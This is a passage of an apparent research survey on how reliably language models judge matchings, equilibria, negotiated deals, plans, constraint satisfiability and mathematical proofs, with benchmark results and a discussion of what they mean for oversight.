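Training can improve the matchings a model produces without fixing its failures in large markets. Hosseini and colleagues trained Qwen-QwQ-32B on 10,000 worked examples of the standard matching procedure, in markets with up to 50 participants per side. The trained model produced a stable matching every time in the small and medium markets, but never in the largest ones. They did not report the trained model's judgments of whether a given matching was stable.

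All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so current models would probably score higher. They may still struggle with near-misses, since a judge that skips comparisons can easily miss a single blocking pair. Newer models would need to be tested to see how much of this weakness remains.

### A bluffing strategy that looked like an equilibrium

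Equilibrium claims can look convincing and be badly wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects one such claim from the study's first version. The mistaken strategy came from the researchers' simplified model of a game, so it isn't evidence of how often model judges err, but it does show what a judge would have to calculate to catch the mistake.

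In each round of the game, two players privately receive a number from 1 to 6. Each claims a number at least as high as the one received, and each chooses a threshold. A player challenges the opponent if the opponent's claim reaches that threshold, and a threshold of 7 means never challenging. The points are:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Higher claim | 3 to the player who made it |
| Equal claims | 1 to each player |
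| A challenge catches a bluff | 4 to the challenger, −4 to the bluffer |
| A challenge hits an honest claim | −2 to the challenger, 2 to the honest player |

In the original candidate strategy, the player bluffs only with a 1, 2 or 3, with probability 2/7, 1/3 or 2/5 respectively, and always claims 6 when bluffing. The player also challenges every claim of 5 or 6. This sounds sensible because the player sometimes bluffs with a weak number and distrusts high claims.

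If both players follow this strategy, each averages about 1.40 points per round. But a player who knows the opponent is following it can do much better by making two changes.

1. The opponent never challenges a claim of 4, so the player can safely claim 4 with a 1, 2 or 3. This adds about 0.72 points per round.
2. The opponent never bluffs with a claim of 5, so challenging a 5 always costs 2 points. The opponent claims 5 in one round out of six, so challenging only claims of 6 saves another 0.33.

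Together, these changes add 1.05 points per round, matching the gain from the best response that Pechon-Elkins and Chun report. This gain is the strategy's exploitability, and it is 75% of what the strategy earns against itself.

They then used a game-solving program to find an actual equilibrium. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and everyone else is honest. The threshold is 4, 5 or 6 with probability 3/16 each, and 7 with probability 7/16.

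Checking this equilibrium takes less work than finding it. The four claims from 3 to 6 are equally common, and each is a bluff one time in three. A challenge therefore gains 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 points on average, so no player can gain by changing the threshold. The next table gives the average payoff of a bluff.

| Claim | Average points from comparing claims | Chance of a challenge | Average payoff of a bluff |
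|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3/16 | 1.00 − 4 × 3/16 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 6/16 | 1.75 − 4 × 6/16 = 0.25 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 9/16 | 2.50 − 4 × 9/16 = 0.25 |

Every bluff is worth 0.25, however high the claim. An honest claim of 1 or 2 is worth nothing, so players with those numbers should bluff. An honest 3 is also worth 0.25, and honest claims from 4 to 6 are worth more. No player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

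A model judge could write out this argument in words. But it would have to compute the payoffs, because neither the description of the candidate strategy nor its average score shows that it is exploitable. At this equilibrium, each player averages 1.375 points, slightly less than the 1.40 from the candidate strategy.

A recording error in the first version of the study also produced apparent evidence for its candidate. Two of the language models playing the game often returned empty answers, which the software recorded as honest claims of 1. This lowered the models' recorded bluffing rate, which fell to about 34%, the rate at which the candidate bluffs with a 1, 2 or 3. Among the answers that weren't empty, the bluffing rate in the last two rounds was about 52%. At the equilibrium found by the solver, it would be 67%.

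### How negotiation studies measure efficiency

Several recent studies of negotiating agents use the agents' preferences to calculate whether their deals are Pareto optimal, instead of asking a model to judge the deals.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. The agents negotiate a price and other terms, such as delivery time or length of lease. Each agent has a monetary value for every term but can't see the other side's values. The scoring program has both sets of values.

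Pareto optimality is simple to check when the two sides can adjust the price. Suppose a buyer values express delivery at $8 and it costs the seller $3. If a deal leaves it out, they could add it and raise the price by $5, which would make the buyer $3 better off and the seller $2 better off. Any change in the terms that raises a deal's combined value can benefit both sides at a suitable price. A deal between one buyer and one seller is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when its combined value is as high as possible. The price doesn't affect the combined value, because the seller receives what the buyer pays.

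For each term, the program adds the two sides' values for each option and chooses the option with the highest sum, so it doesn't need to search every combination of terms. Because the two sides can use money to split any gain, a deal's share of the maximum total is also a valid test of Pareto optimality here, unlike in the earlier example of two agents dividing two goods.

The five models that Liu and colleagues tested reached deals worth on average between 57% and 67% of the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within five percentage points of the maximum in 21.2% of its agreements, more often than any other model. Three-quarters of the tasks are markets with several buyers or sellers, where the maximum is the best deal available to any pair. A shortfall there can mean that an agent chose the wrong partner, even if the pair reached the best deal open to them.

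*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, because the value of its contracts depends on later events. In the main setting, a customer and a caterer agree on deliveries over several weeks, while ingredient prices change and food spoils or goes missing. The agents write the contracts in ordinary language, so no program can evaluate them directly.

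In the study's test suite, ContractSim, a language model first translates the contract into structured data on prices, deliveries, payments and what happens if something goes wrong. Programs then work out each side's best course of action within the contract and calculate the expected value for each side. Another calculation sets a minimum value for one side and looks for the contract that is best for the other. Repeating this with different minimums traces out the Pareto frontier, which is the set of Pareto optimal contracts.

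The frontier is drawn from contracts that the agents can fulfil with at least 95% probability and whose clauses the programs can represent. A contract on the frontier is Pareto optimal among those contracts, but an unusual clause that the programs can't represent might still help both sides.

Pairs of recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Sajja and colleagues checked the translations by hand and found no errors. When prices and deliveries had no randomness, some contracts were on the frontier. In one high-randomness setting, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal.

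In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a model judge only after a program has found the answer. They train a small model to treat a conversation as a game between itself and the user. The user can ask a vague or a detailed question, and the model can answer directly, ask for clarification, or do both. Before replying, the model writes a table of payoffs for the six combinations and looks for the one with the highest joint welfare, defined as the square root of the product of the two payoffs. When all payoffs are positive, this combination is Pareto optimal, because any change that helped one side and hurt neither would increase the product.

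Zhu and colleagues had the model solve the table in text, without an external solver, to keep training simple. To test the model, they computed the correct combinations with a program and asked a judge whether the model's reasoning matched them. The trained model scored 90% to 96% on four kinds of question, compared with 29% to 53% before training.

These scores measure how well the small model solved the tables. The judge had the easier task of comparing reasoning with a known answer, which is closer to marking with an answer key than to checking a formal objective. The small model also estimated the payoffs in the table itself, so it can solve the table correctly and still misjudge what the user wants.

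### What the use of programs concedes

All these researchers had language models available but used programs to compute the formal answer, so they did not rely on verbal checking for this step, at least as a standard of truth. GTAlign used a program even for a table with only six combinations. This is weak evidence about how often a model would be wrong, because someone who already has the preferences as data can write a short program that is faster, cheaper and exact. They would have good reason to prefer it even to a judge that was right 99% of the time.

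The decision also limits what their results can show about model judges. None of the negotiation studies gives a judge both sides' preferences and a finished deal, then compares its verdict on Pareto optimality with the program's. The bluffing audit doesn't have a judge verify an equilibrium, and none of these works tests verdicts on envy-freeness. Their scores for playing and negotiating can't replace these tests, for two reasons.

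A model might negotiate badly but still judge outcomes well, or reach an efficient deal without being able to recognise one. One reason is that a negotiator usually lacks the facts needed to judge the outcome. A buyer in AgenticPay who doesn't know that express delivery costs the seller $3 can't tell whether leaving it out wastes value, but a judge with access to both sides' preferences could. A negotiator also has other aims. It may refuse an efficient deal in the hope of a better price, or accept a poor one to avoid having no deal.

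The matching results don't transfer directly either. Checking stability requires only rankings, with no arithmetic. Checking envy-freeness takes about as many comparisons, since each agent compares its share with everyone else's, but it may require adding up the values in each share first. Checking randomised equilibria or Pareto optimality can take far more work, as explained earlier.

AgenticPay already has most of what is needed to test directly whether a model can judge Pareto optimality. Its program has the best value for every term, so it could generate Pareto optimal deals and make some of them no longer optimal by changing a single term. A model judge would receive both sides' values and each finished deal, and the program would supply the correct answers. If some changes cost a dollar and others a hundred, the test would also show how large a loss must be for the judge to detect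 it.

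## Can models tell whether a plan or an assignment obeys its rules?

In 2024, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer on two of four tasks that involved checking a plan or an assignment. Such checks should be among the easier jobs for a model judge, because they take a single pass. By 2026, two fairly small models could name the first faulty step of a plan 93% of the time. The evidence on assignments is weaker, because most studies test whether models can find a solution or say whether one exists.

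A model solves a problem when it produces a plan or an assignment, and it judges when it checks whether a given one obeys the rules. Many published scores come from systems that do both, so a rise in the score may come from better judging, better solving or more attempts.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on four tasks where a short program can check any answer:

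- Game of 24: combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.
- Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same puzzle with misleading names, so that putting a block down becomes "succumb".

GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt then had GPT-4 judge whether the answer was correct. If GPT-4 rejected the answer, its criticism went into the next prompt and it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. Stechly and colleagues split this process into three skills: accepting or rejecting an answer, explaining what is wrong with it, and using the explanation to write a better one. They measured the first skill separately, and it is the only one that produces a verdict.

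| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 82.4% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

(For Blocksworld, the study gives an accuracy of 71.8%, but its error counts add up to 88 wrong verdicts out of 500, which makes 82.4%.)

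On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every answer, and its accuracy looked respectable only because most of the answers were wrong. On the other two tasks, its verdicts did help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The next table shows how many problems the whole system solved. In the last two columns, a sound checker replaced GPT-4 as the judge. The checker also accepted every correct answer.

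| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Checker that says only "wrong" | Checker, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 did worse when it relied on its own verdicts than when it kept its first guess. This follows from the judge's error rates. In graph colouring, 16% of first attempts were correct, so a judge that rejects 95.8% of correct answers would accept a correct answer on fewer than 1% of problems in the first round. In Game of 24, 87% of the judge's verdicts were right in the separate test. But if each attempt has a 5% chance of being right and the error rates in the first table apply, the judge accepts a correct answer in about 4% of rounds and a wrong one in about 10%, so only about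 29% of the answers it accepts are correct.

The sound checker increased the share of problems solved. In the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, with no feedback on its failures, so the checker helped only by picking out a correct answer when GPT-4 produced one. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little. That fits three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the share of problems solved from 60% to 87%.

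GPT-4's explanations were also unreliable. In graph colouring, it cited links that did not exist and got the colours of points wrong. In Game of 24, when Stechly and colleagues gave it only correct expressions, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it rejected some expressions even after doing the arithmetic correctly.

### What kind of fault does the judge have to recognise?

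Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, tested plan validation separately from plan writing. Their questions cover 13 domains, including moving cars by ferry and household chores, and a model had to place each proposed sequence of actions in one of four categories:

1. It contains an action that doesn't make sense in the domain, such as driving a car into an aeroplane when no such action exists.
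2. All its actions exist, but one is impossible when its turn comes.
3. Every action is possible, but the goal doesn't hold at the end.
4. It is a valid plan.

GPT-4o chose the right category 53.8% of the time, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did so 63.1% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. (The study's introduction gives 52.5% for GPT-4o, but its results list that score for another task.)

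The same models also answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sequence made sense, could run, or was a plan. o1-preview answered 90.0% correctly and GPT-4o 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each question concerns only one property, so a model can answer it without working out exactly what is wrong. That may be enough for an overseer who only blocks bad plans, but an agent that has to repair a plan needs to know what is wrong with it.

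Kokel and colleagues limited GPT-4o and the other ordinary models to 1,024 tokens per answer, while o1-preview had no such limit and used about 5,700 on average for multiple-choice questions. A judge may need more than 1,024 tokens to write out the full state after every action, so the limit may explain some of the gap between the models.

Training on similar questions helped a much smaller model, but mostly in the domains used for training. After Kokel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight of the domains, it correctly classified 87.5% of new sequences from those domains, but only 54.0% of sequences from the five domains left out of training. A good score in one domain is therefore weak evidence that the same judge will do well under different rules.

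### A plan that fails at its ninth step

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) has a short example that shows what the judge has to track. Letters replace the paper's block names here. Block E starts on B, B on A, and A on D, while C stands alone. The goal is to have C on B, B on E, and A on D. A hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

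| Steps | Actions | Towers afterwards, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | D-A-B-E, C |
| 1–2 | Take E off B and put it on the table | D-A-B, C, E |
| 3–4 | Take B off A and put it on the table | D-A, B, C, E |
| 5–6 | Pick up C and stack it on B | D-A, B-C, E |
| 7–8 | Pick up E and stack it on C | D-A, B-C-E |
| 9–10 | Pick up B and stack it on E | Impossible, because C is on B |
| 11–12 | Pick up A and stack it on D | |

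This plan looks fine on a quick reading. A judge that compares the goal with the list of actions will find an action for each of the goal's three parts: step 6 stacks C on B, step 10 stacks B on E, and step 12 stacks A on D.

A judge can also make a subtler mistake at step 9. Step 4 was the last action that moved B, and it left B on the table with nothing on top. A judge that looks back for what happened to B may stop there and conclude that the hand can lift it. But step 6 put C on B. To catch the fault, the judge has to update its record of B even when the plan moves C.

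The fix is to build the tower from the bottom. After putting E on the table, the hand should stack B directly on E and then C on B. Block A can stay where it is.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote this plan and then correctly rejected it at step 9. In its explanation, it correctly wrote that C was on B but incorrectly wrote that B was not on the table. When it later checked a valid plan for the same problem, its written record of the state listed C as both clear (with nothing on top) and not clear. The verdict was still correct because no later action involved C. If the next action had been to lift C, the verdict would have depended on which entry the model used.

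### Making the judge write down the state

Bohnet and colleagues tested whether better instructions could overcome the weakness reported in the 2024 study. They used the same kind of loop, with up to ten rounds of criticism and revision, but gave the judge the formal rules of the domain and a fixed procedure. For every action, the judge had to quote its required conditions, check each one and write out the resulting state. It then had to label the plan as correct, wrong or short of the goal.

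They also ran the loop with VAL in place of the judge. VAL is a standard program that validates plans by simulating every action exactly. The next table shows the share of problems for which Gemini 1.5 Pro ended with a valid plan.

| Task | First attempt | Model as judge | VAL as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
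| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

(Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid involves moving a robot through rooms with keys.)

The model's own verdicts helped on every task, so the 2024 result did not reflect a permanent limit on language models. The model as judge achieved about 95% of the improvement that VAL did on the easier Logistics problems, and about 30% on the harder Mini-Grid problems.

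Much of the improvement came from the instructions in the judge's prompt. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and reran the loop on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, where about 56% of first attempts were valid.

| Judge's instructions | Valid plans at the end |
|---|---|
| Formal rules and the three-part procedure | 79.5% |
| The procedure without the formal rules | 74.4% |
| Only "verify each action" and "do not omit steps" | 64.0% |
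| Only a request to reason through the plan | 57.5% |

Self-criticism barely helped with the last prompt. Another test used the 2024 study's prompt templates on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the problems were in ordinary language, self-criticism raised the share solved only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With formal notation, the share rose from 40.3% to 47.3%, and when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. The newer model alone therefore doesn't explain the better results.

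The remaining errors were mostly false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. GPT-4 had made the opposite error on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. The change matters for oversight because when the model wrongly accepts a plan, the loop stops and presents that plan as correct. If the loop with VAL runs out of rounds, the user knows that the last plan is invalid. On the problems with three to seven blocks, 20.5% of the final plans were invalid with the model as judge, compared with 7.3% with VAL.

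These figures all measure solving, because each counts the valid plans the system finally produced. They show that the verdicts were useful, but the share of bad plans a judge accepts also depends on how many bad plans it sees and how many chances it gets to accept one.

### Naming the first faulty step

In ACPBench Hard, a newer version of the validation test, the model receives a faulty plan and has to give the number of the first action that fails, with no categories to choose from. A lucky guess is unlikely, and the answer tells an agent where to start repairing the plan. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B each scored 93.1% on this task with reasoning switched on, or 9 errors in 130 questions. The average for all the models tested was 45.5%, but some were tiny, with as few as 0.8 billion parameters.

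Huang and colleagues also varied how much the models could reason. Across the benchmark's eight tasks combined, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% when it answered directly, 62.0% when it reasoned first, and 53.6% when it worked as an agent that kept notes in files. In a statistical analysis of the answers, performance improved with larger models and longer reasoning on some tasks, including plan validation and working out the result of a single action.

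Tasks that require the model to rule things out improved much less. In one question, the model must name an action that can never become possible, whatever the agent does first. Qwen3.5-27B found the first faulty step 93.1% of the time but answered this question correctly only 6.9% of the time. Finding a faulty step requires following one sequence of states, while showing that an action is never possible requires considering every state the agent could reach. The same distinction separated the short checks from the exponentially long ones earlier.

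When Huang and colleagues told the models to write a program that lists the possible states, Qwen3.5-27B's validation score fell to 55.4% and Gemma-4-12B's fell to 28.5%. On the tasks where they classified the failures, most of Qwen's programs described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. If the formal rules already exist, a validator such as VAL removes the need for the model to write this program.

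### Good planners still need a validator

Language models have also become much better at writing plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, whereas those in the set that many earlier studies used had at most five. The models could not use tools.

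Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the problems, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved none. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. GPT-4 had solved only 4% of Mystery Blocksworld problems on its first attempt, so models have become less dependent on familiar words.

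But Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to decide which plans counted as solutions and discarded every plan that failed, so the models did not have to identify their own failures. Without a validator, a user could not reliably tell Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 valid plans from its output for the other 115 problems.

A model that can write a valid 200-step plan is probably fairly good at following one, but when it writes the plan, it can choose one that is easy to follow. In Blocksworld, Gemini often kept the state simple by moving every block to the table and then building the required towers from scratch. A judge has to follow whatever plan it receives, including one that moves blocks back and forth between half-built towers. The study reports no model verdicts on other agents' plans, so it can't show how much of the models' planning skill carries over to judging.

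### Saying that a solution exists

Besides solving a constraint problem or judging a proposed solution, a model can be asked to decide whether any solution exists. As in judging, the answer is yes or no, but the model receives only the rules, with no proposed assignment to check. Word limits, required formats and maximum beam loads are all constraints, but most studies of this task use puzzles and logical formulas, because solver software can supply the right answers.

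In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 329 such problems, including scheduling golfers into groups and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Of these problems, 228 have a solution. Models had to produce a solution or report that there was none, without using tools, and a program checked the result. The first column below counts an answer as correct if the model was right about whether a solution exists. The second also requires a valid solution whenever there is one.

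| Model | Right about existence | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 42.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| Always "a solution exists" | 69.3% | 0% |
| Always "no solution exists" | 30.7% | 30.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score in the first column is barely better than it would get by always giving the same answer. Pati and colleagues report that it was right about only 17 of the 101 problems with no solution (16.8%). Its total score implies that it answered "a solution exists" for about 220 of the 228 problems that had one, and gave a valid solution for only 44 of them. They ran this model without extended reasoning, which probably made the gap larger. With a Python environment that included solvers, the share of its answers that were fully correct rose to 70.5%.

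Other models made the opposite mistake and reported that no solution existed when they had failed to find one. Pati and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately hard by keeping only problems that at least one leading model had failed.

### A habit of answering "satisfiable"

Two studies of logical formulas make it easier to tell reasoning from habit, because they report results separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

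Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used formulas in which every rule involves at most two facts. A program can solve these quickly, and a short chain of reasoning is enough to prove that one is unsatisfiable. Suppose a party has four rules:

- If Ann comes, Ben comes.
- If Ben comes, Ann stays away.
- If Ann stays away, Cal comes.
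- If Cal comes, Ann comes.

If Ann comes, then Ben comes and Ann must stay away. If Ann stays away, then Cal comes and Ann must come. Both options lead to a contradiction, so no guest list obeys all four rules.

Llama 70B was right 1.7% of the time on unsatisfiable formulas of this kind with ten rules, and 100% of the time on a family of satisfiable formulas of the same length. When it also had to provide an assignment for the satisfiable formulas, only 1.7% of its assignments were valid. These results fit a habit of answering "satisfiable" far better than an ability to find solutions.

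Reasoning models did much better on short formulas. Qwen3-Next correctly identified 98.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas with ten rules and gave valid assignments for 91.7% of the satisfiable ones. But with 100 rules, its accuracy on the unsatisfiable formulas fell to 76.7%, and the accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 95.0% to 40.0%.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, asked three models to give only their verdicts. On random formulas, Llama 4 judged every satisfiable one correctly and every unsatisfiable one incorrectly.

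Llama 3.3 did much better on the standard form of one well-known kind of unsatisfiable formula. Each of these formulas states that every pigeon must have its own hole, but there is one fewer hole than there are pigeons. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five test formulas unsatisfiable. When Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the order of the rules, which doesn't change the logic, the model's accuracy fell to 6.7%. Some of its correct verdicts had evidently depended on how the formulas were written, so a benchmark that used only the standard form would have overstated its ability.

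How hard a formula was for a solver did not predict how hard it was for a model. Verma compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas of similar size and density, one of which took a solver up to 51 times as much search as the other. Two models did better on the family that was easier for the solver, and one did better on the harder family. This limits what we can infer from the complexity results about small cases, because those results describe how the work grows for a method that actually solves the problem, and these models may not have been using such a method.

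Agents also tend to assume that their task is possible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. The agents could declare a task unsolvable, but they did so in fewer than 10% of attempts at the impossible tasks, and almost never for solvable ones. An overseer could therefore take a declaration of "unsolvable" from one of these agents fairly seriously, but could learn very little from its absence. Adding a second model call to criticise the agent's actions did not improve on a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting.

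### Judging an assignment that already exists

The most direct test of judging gives the model both the rules and a complete assignment. The 2024 graph-colouring test did this by giving GPT-4 graphs with a colour assigned to every point. GPT-4 accepted only 5 of the 118 correct colourings, even though checking one only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each link.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also gave models proposed assignments for logical constraints. They tested whether each of twelve models could find the right answer itself, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and whether it used that proposed answer when it had to give its own. They measured each of these in separate trials on the same problems.

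The models could judge some answers that they could not have found themselves, so a weak solver isn't necessarily a weak judge. But they often didn't act on their correct verdicts. When they had to produce their own answer after seeing a proposed assignment, they adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid assignments that they had correctly rejected when judging. One model adopted every invalid assignment, although it had rejected all of them in the judging trials.

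One of their arithmetic examples shows how a partial check can also miss an error. A calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, but the correct answer is 127. A quick check of the last digit misses the error, because 4 × 8 + 5 = 37 ends in 7, and so do both numbers. The same check would have caught 138. A judge that relies on such shortcuts can look reliable on one set of errors and fail on another set of the same size.

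Huang and colleagues found a similar gap inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time and the Qwen3.5 models' own verdicts 50% of the time, on average across sizes and settings. The models' internal activity contained some information about validity that their verdicts did not reflect.

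If one prompt asks a model to inspect a proposed timetable and then issue the final version, the model may issue a faulty timetable even though it could have identified the fault. It is safer for an overseer to request the verdict in a separate call and have ordinary software block the timetable if the verdict is negative. This prevents the model from issuing a timetable it has judged faulty, although the software can't correct a wrong verdict.

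## Do stronger models, longer reasoning or repeated votes make the verdict dependable?

The four usual ways to improve a model judge are a stronger model, more reasoning, several votes, and narrower questions. Researchers have tried all of them on mathematical proofs. A proof, like a plan, fails if a single step is wrong. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but most proofs are in ordinary prose and leave some steps to the reader. The studies therefore treat expert grades as the correct answers, though experts don't always agree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked the same 48 Olympiad solutions. They gave the same mark out of 7 only 58% of the time, though their marks were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

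### A stronger model

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models. The models judged proofs that language models had written for Olympiad-level problems, without seeing a reference solution. In most of the data, a proof counted as correct only if human graders had given it full marks.

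Balanced accuracy, averaged over three datasets and three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap between the small and large models came from false acceptances. The small models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while their false rejection rate was only 1.1 points higher.

The prompt could matter more than the model. A prompt that required a strict check of every step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model began to reject correct proofs.

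Harder proofs separate the models differently. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. It also had each model write its own proofs, which a specially trained verifier scored.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 29.4% |
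| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5% | 95.2% | 61.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many problems as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two were about equally good as judges. Skill at writing proofs is therefore a poor predictor of skill at checking them. The judges' error rates are for difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model had given conflicting verdicts over repeated checks.

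A judge can correctly reject a proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but the figure falls to 55.1% when counting only rejections whose explanation of the flaw matched the experts' analysis.

A reference solution can make a strong model unnecessary. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave each judge a correct proof alongside the one to be graded. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass or fail decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about a hundred times as much. Over four runs, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1%. But an overseer checking a new result usually has no correct proof to compare it with.

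Recent models avoid some of the failures seen in older ones. GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct graph colouring in 2024, whereas GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can tell most good Olympiad proofs from bad ones. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, three GPT-5.5 judges voted on each proof. One of the researchers reviewed ten of the accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but even if one in ten accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would all be correct 35% of the time. The tendency to accept plausible but flawed proofs has persisted longer, as the table shows. Models released since these tests may well do better.

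### More reasoning

Extra reasoning improves a judge's verdicts only up to a point. Grayzel found that GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with human graders rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as many reasoning tokens at its high setting as at its default, but agreed with the graders 84% of the time at both. Ten of its 200 verdicts changed, but the improvements and new mistakes cancelled out.

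Kong and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at its two highest reasoning settings. The higher setting raised its score for writing undergraduate proofs from 53.3% to 64.5%, but hardly changed its verdicts on other models' proofs. One possible reason is that a prover can use extra reasoning to try another approach when the first fails, while a judge that has accepted a bad step gets no signal to recheck it.

More reasoning made verdicts more repeatable. Naik and colleagues asked each judge about the same proof three times, and for every model, all three verdicts matched more often at higher reasoning effort.

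### A repeatable verdict can still be wrong

Repeating a question shows how much a judge's verdict varies, but not whether it is right. A judge that calls every proof valid will give the same verdict every time, even for flawed proofs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each model chose the better of two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same question. Taking the majority of 11 votes was enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. The two answers were close in quality and their order changed between trials, so some of the variation may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

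Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Setting it to zero cut the variation from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But when Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. In those five cases, more votes would only have made each of the two contradictory majorities more stable.

### When voting helps

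Voting reduces errors that differ from judge to judge. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 98.0% of the time.

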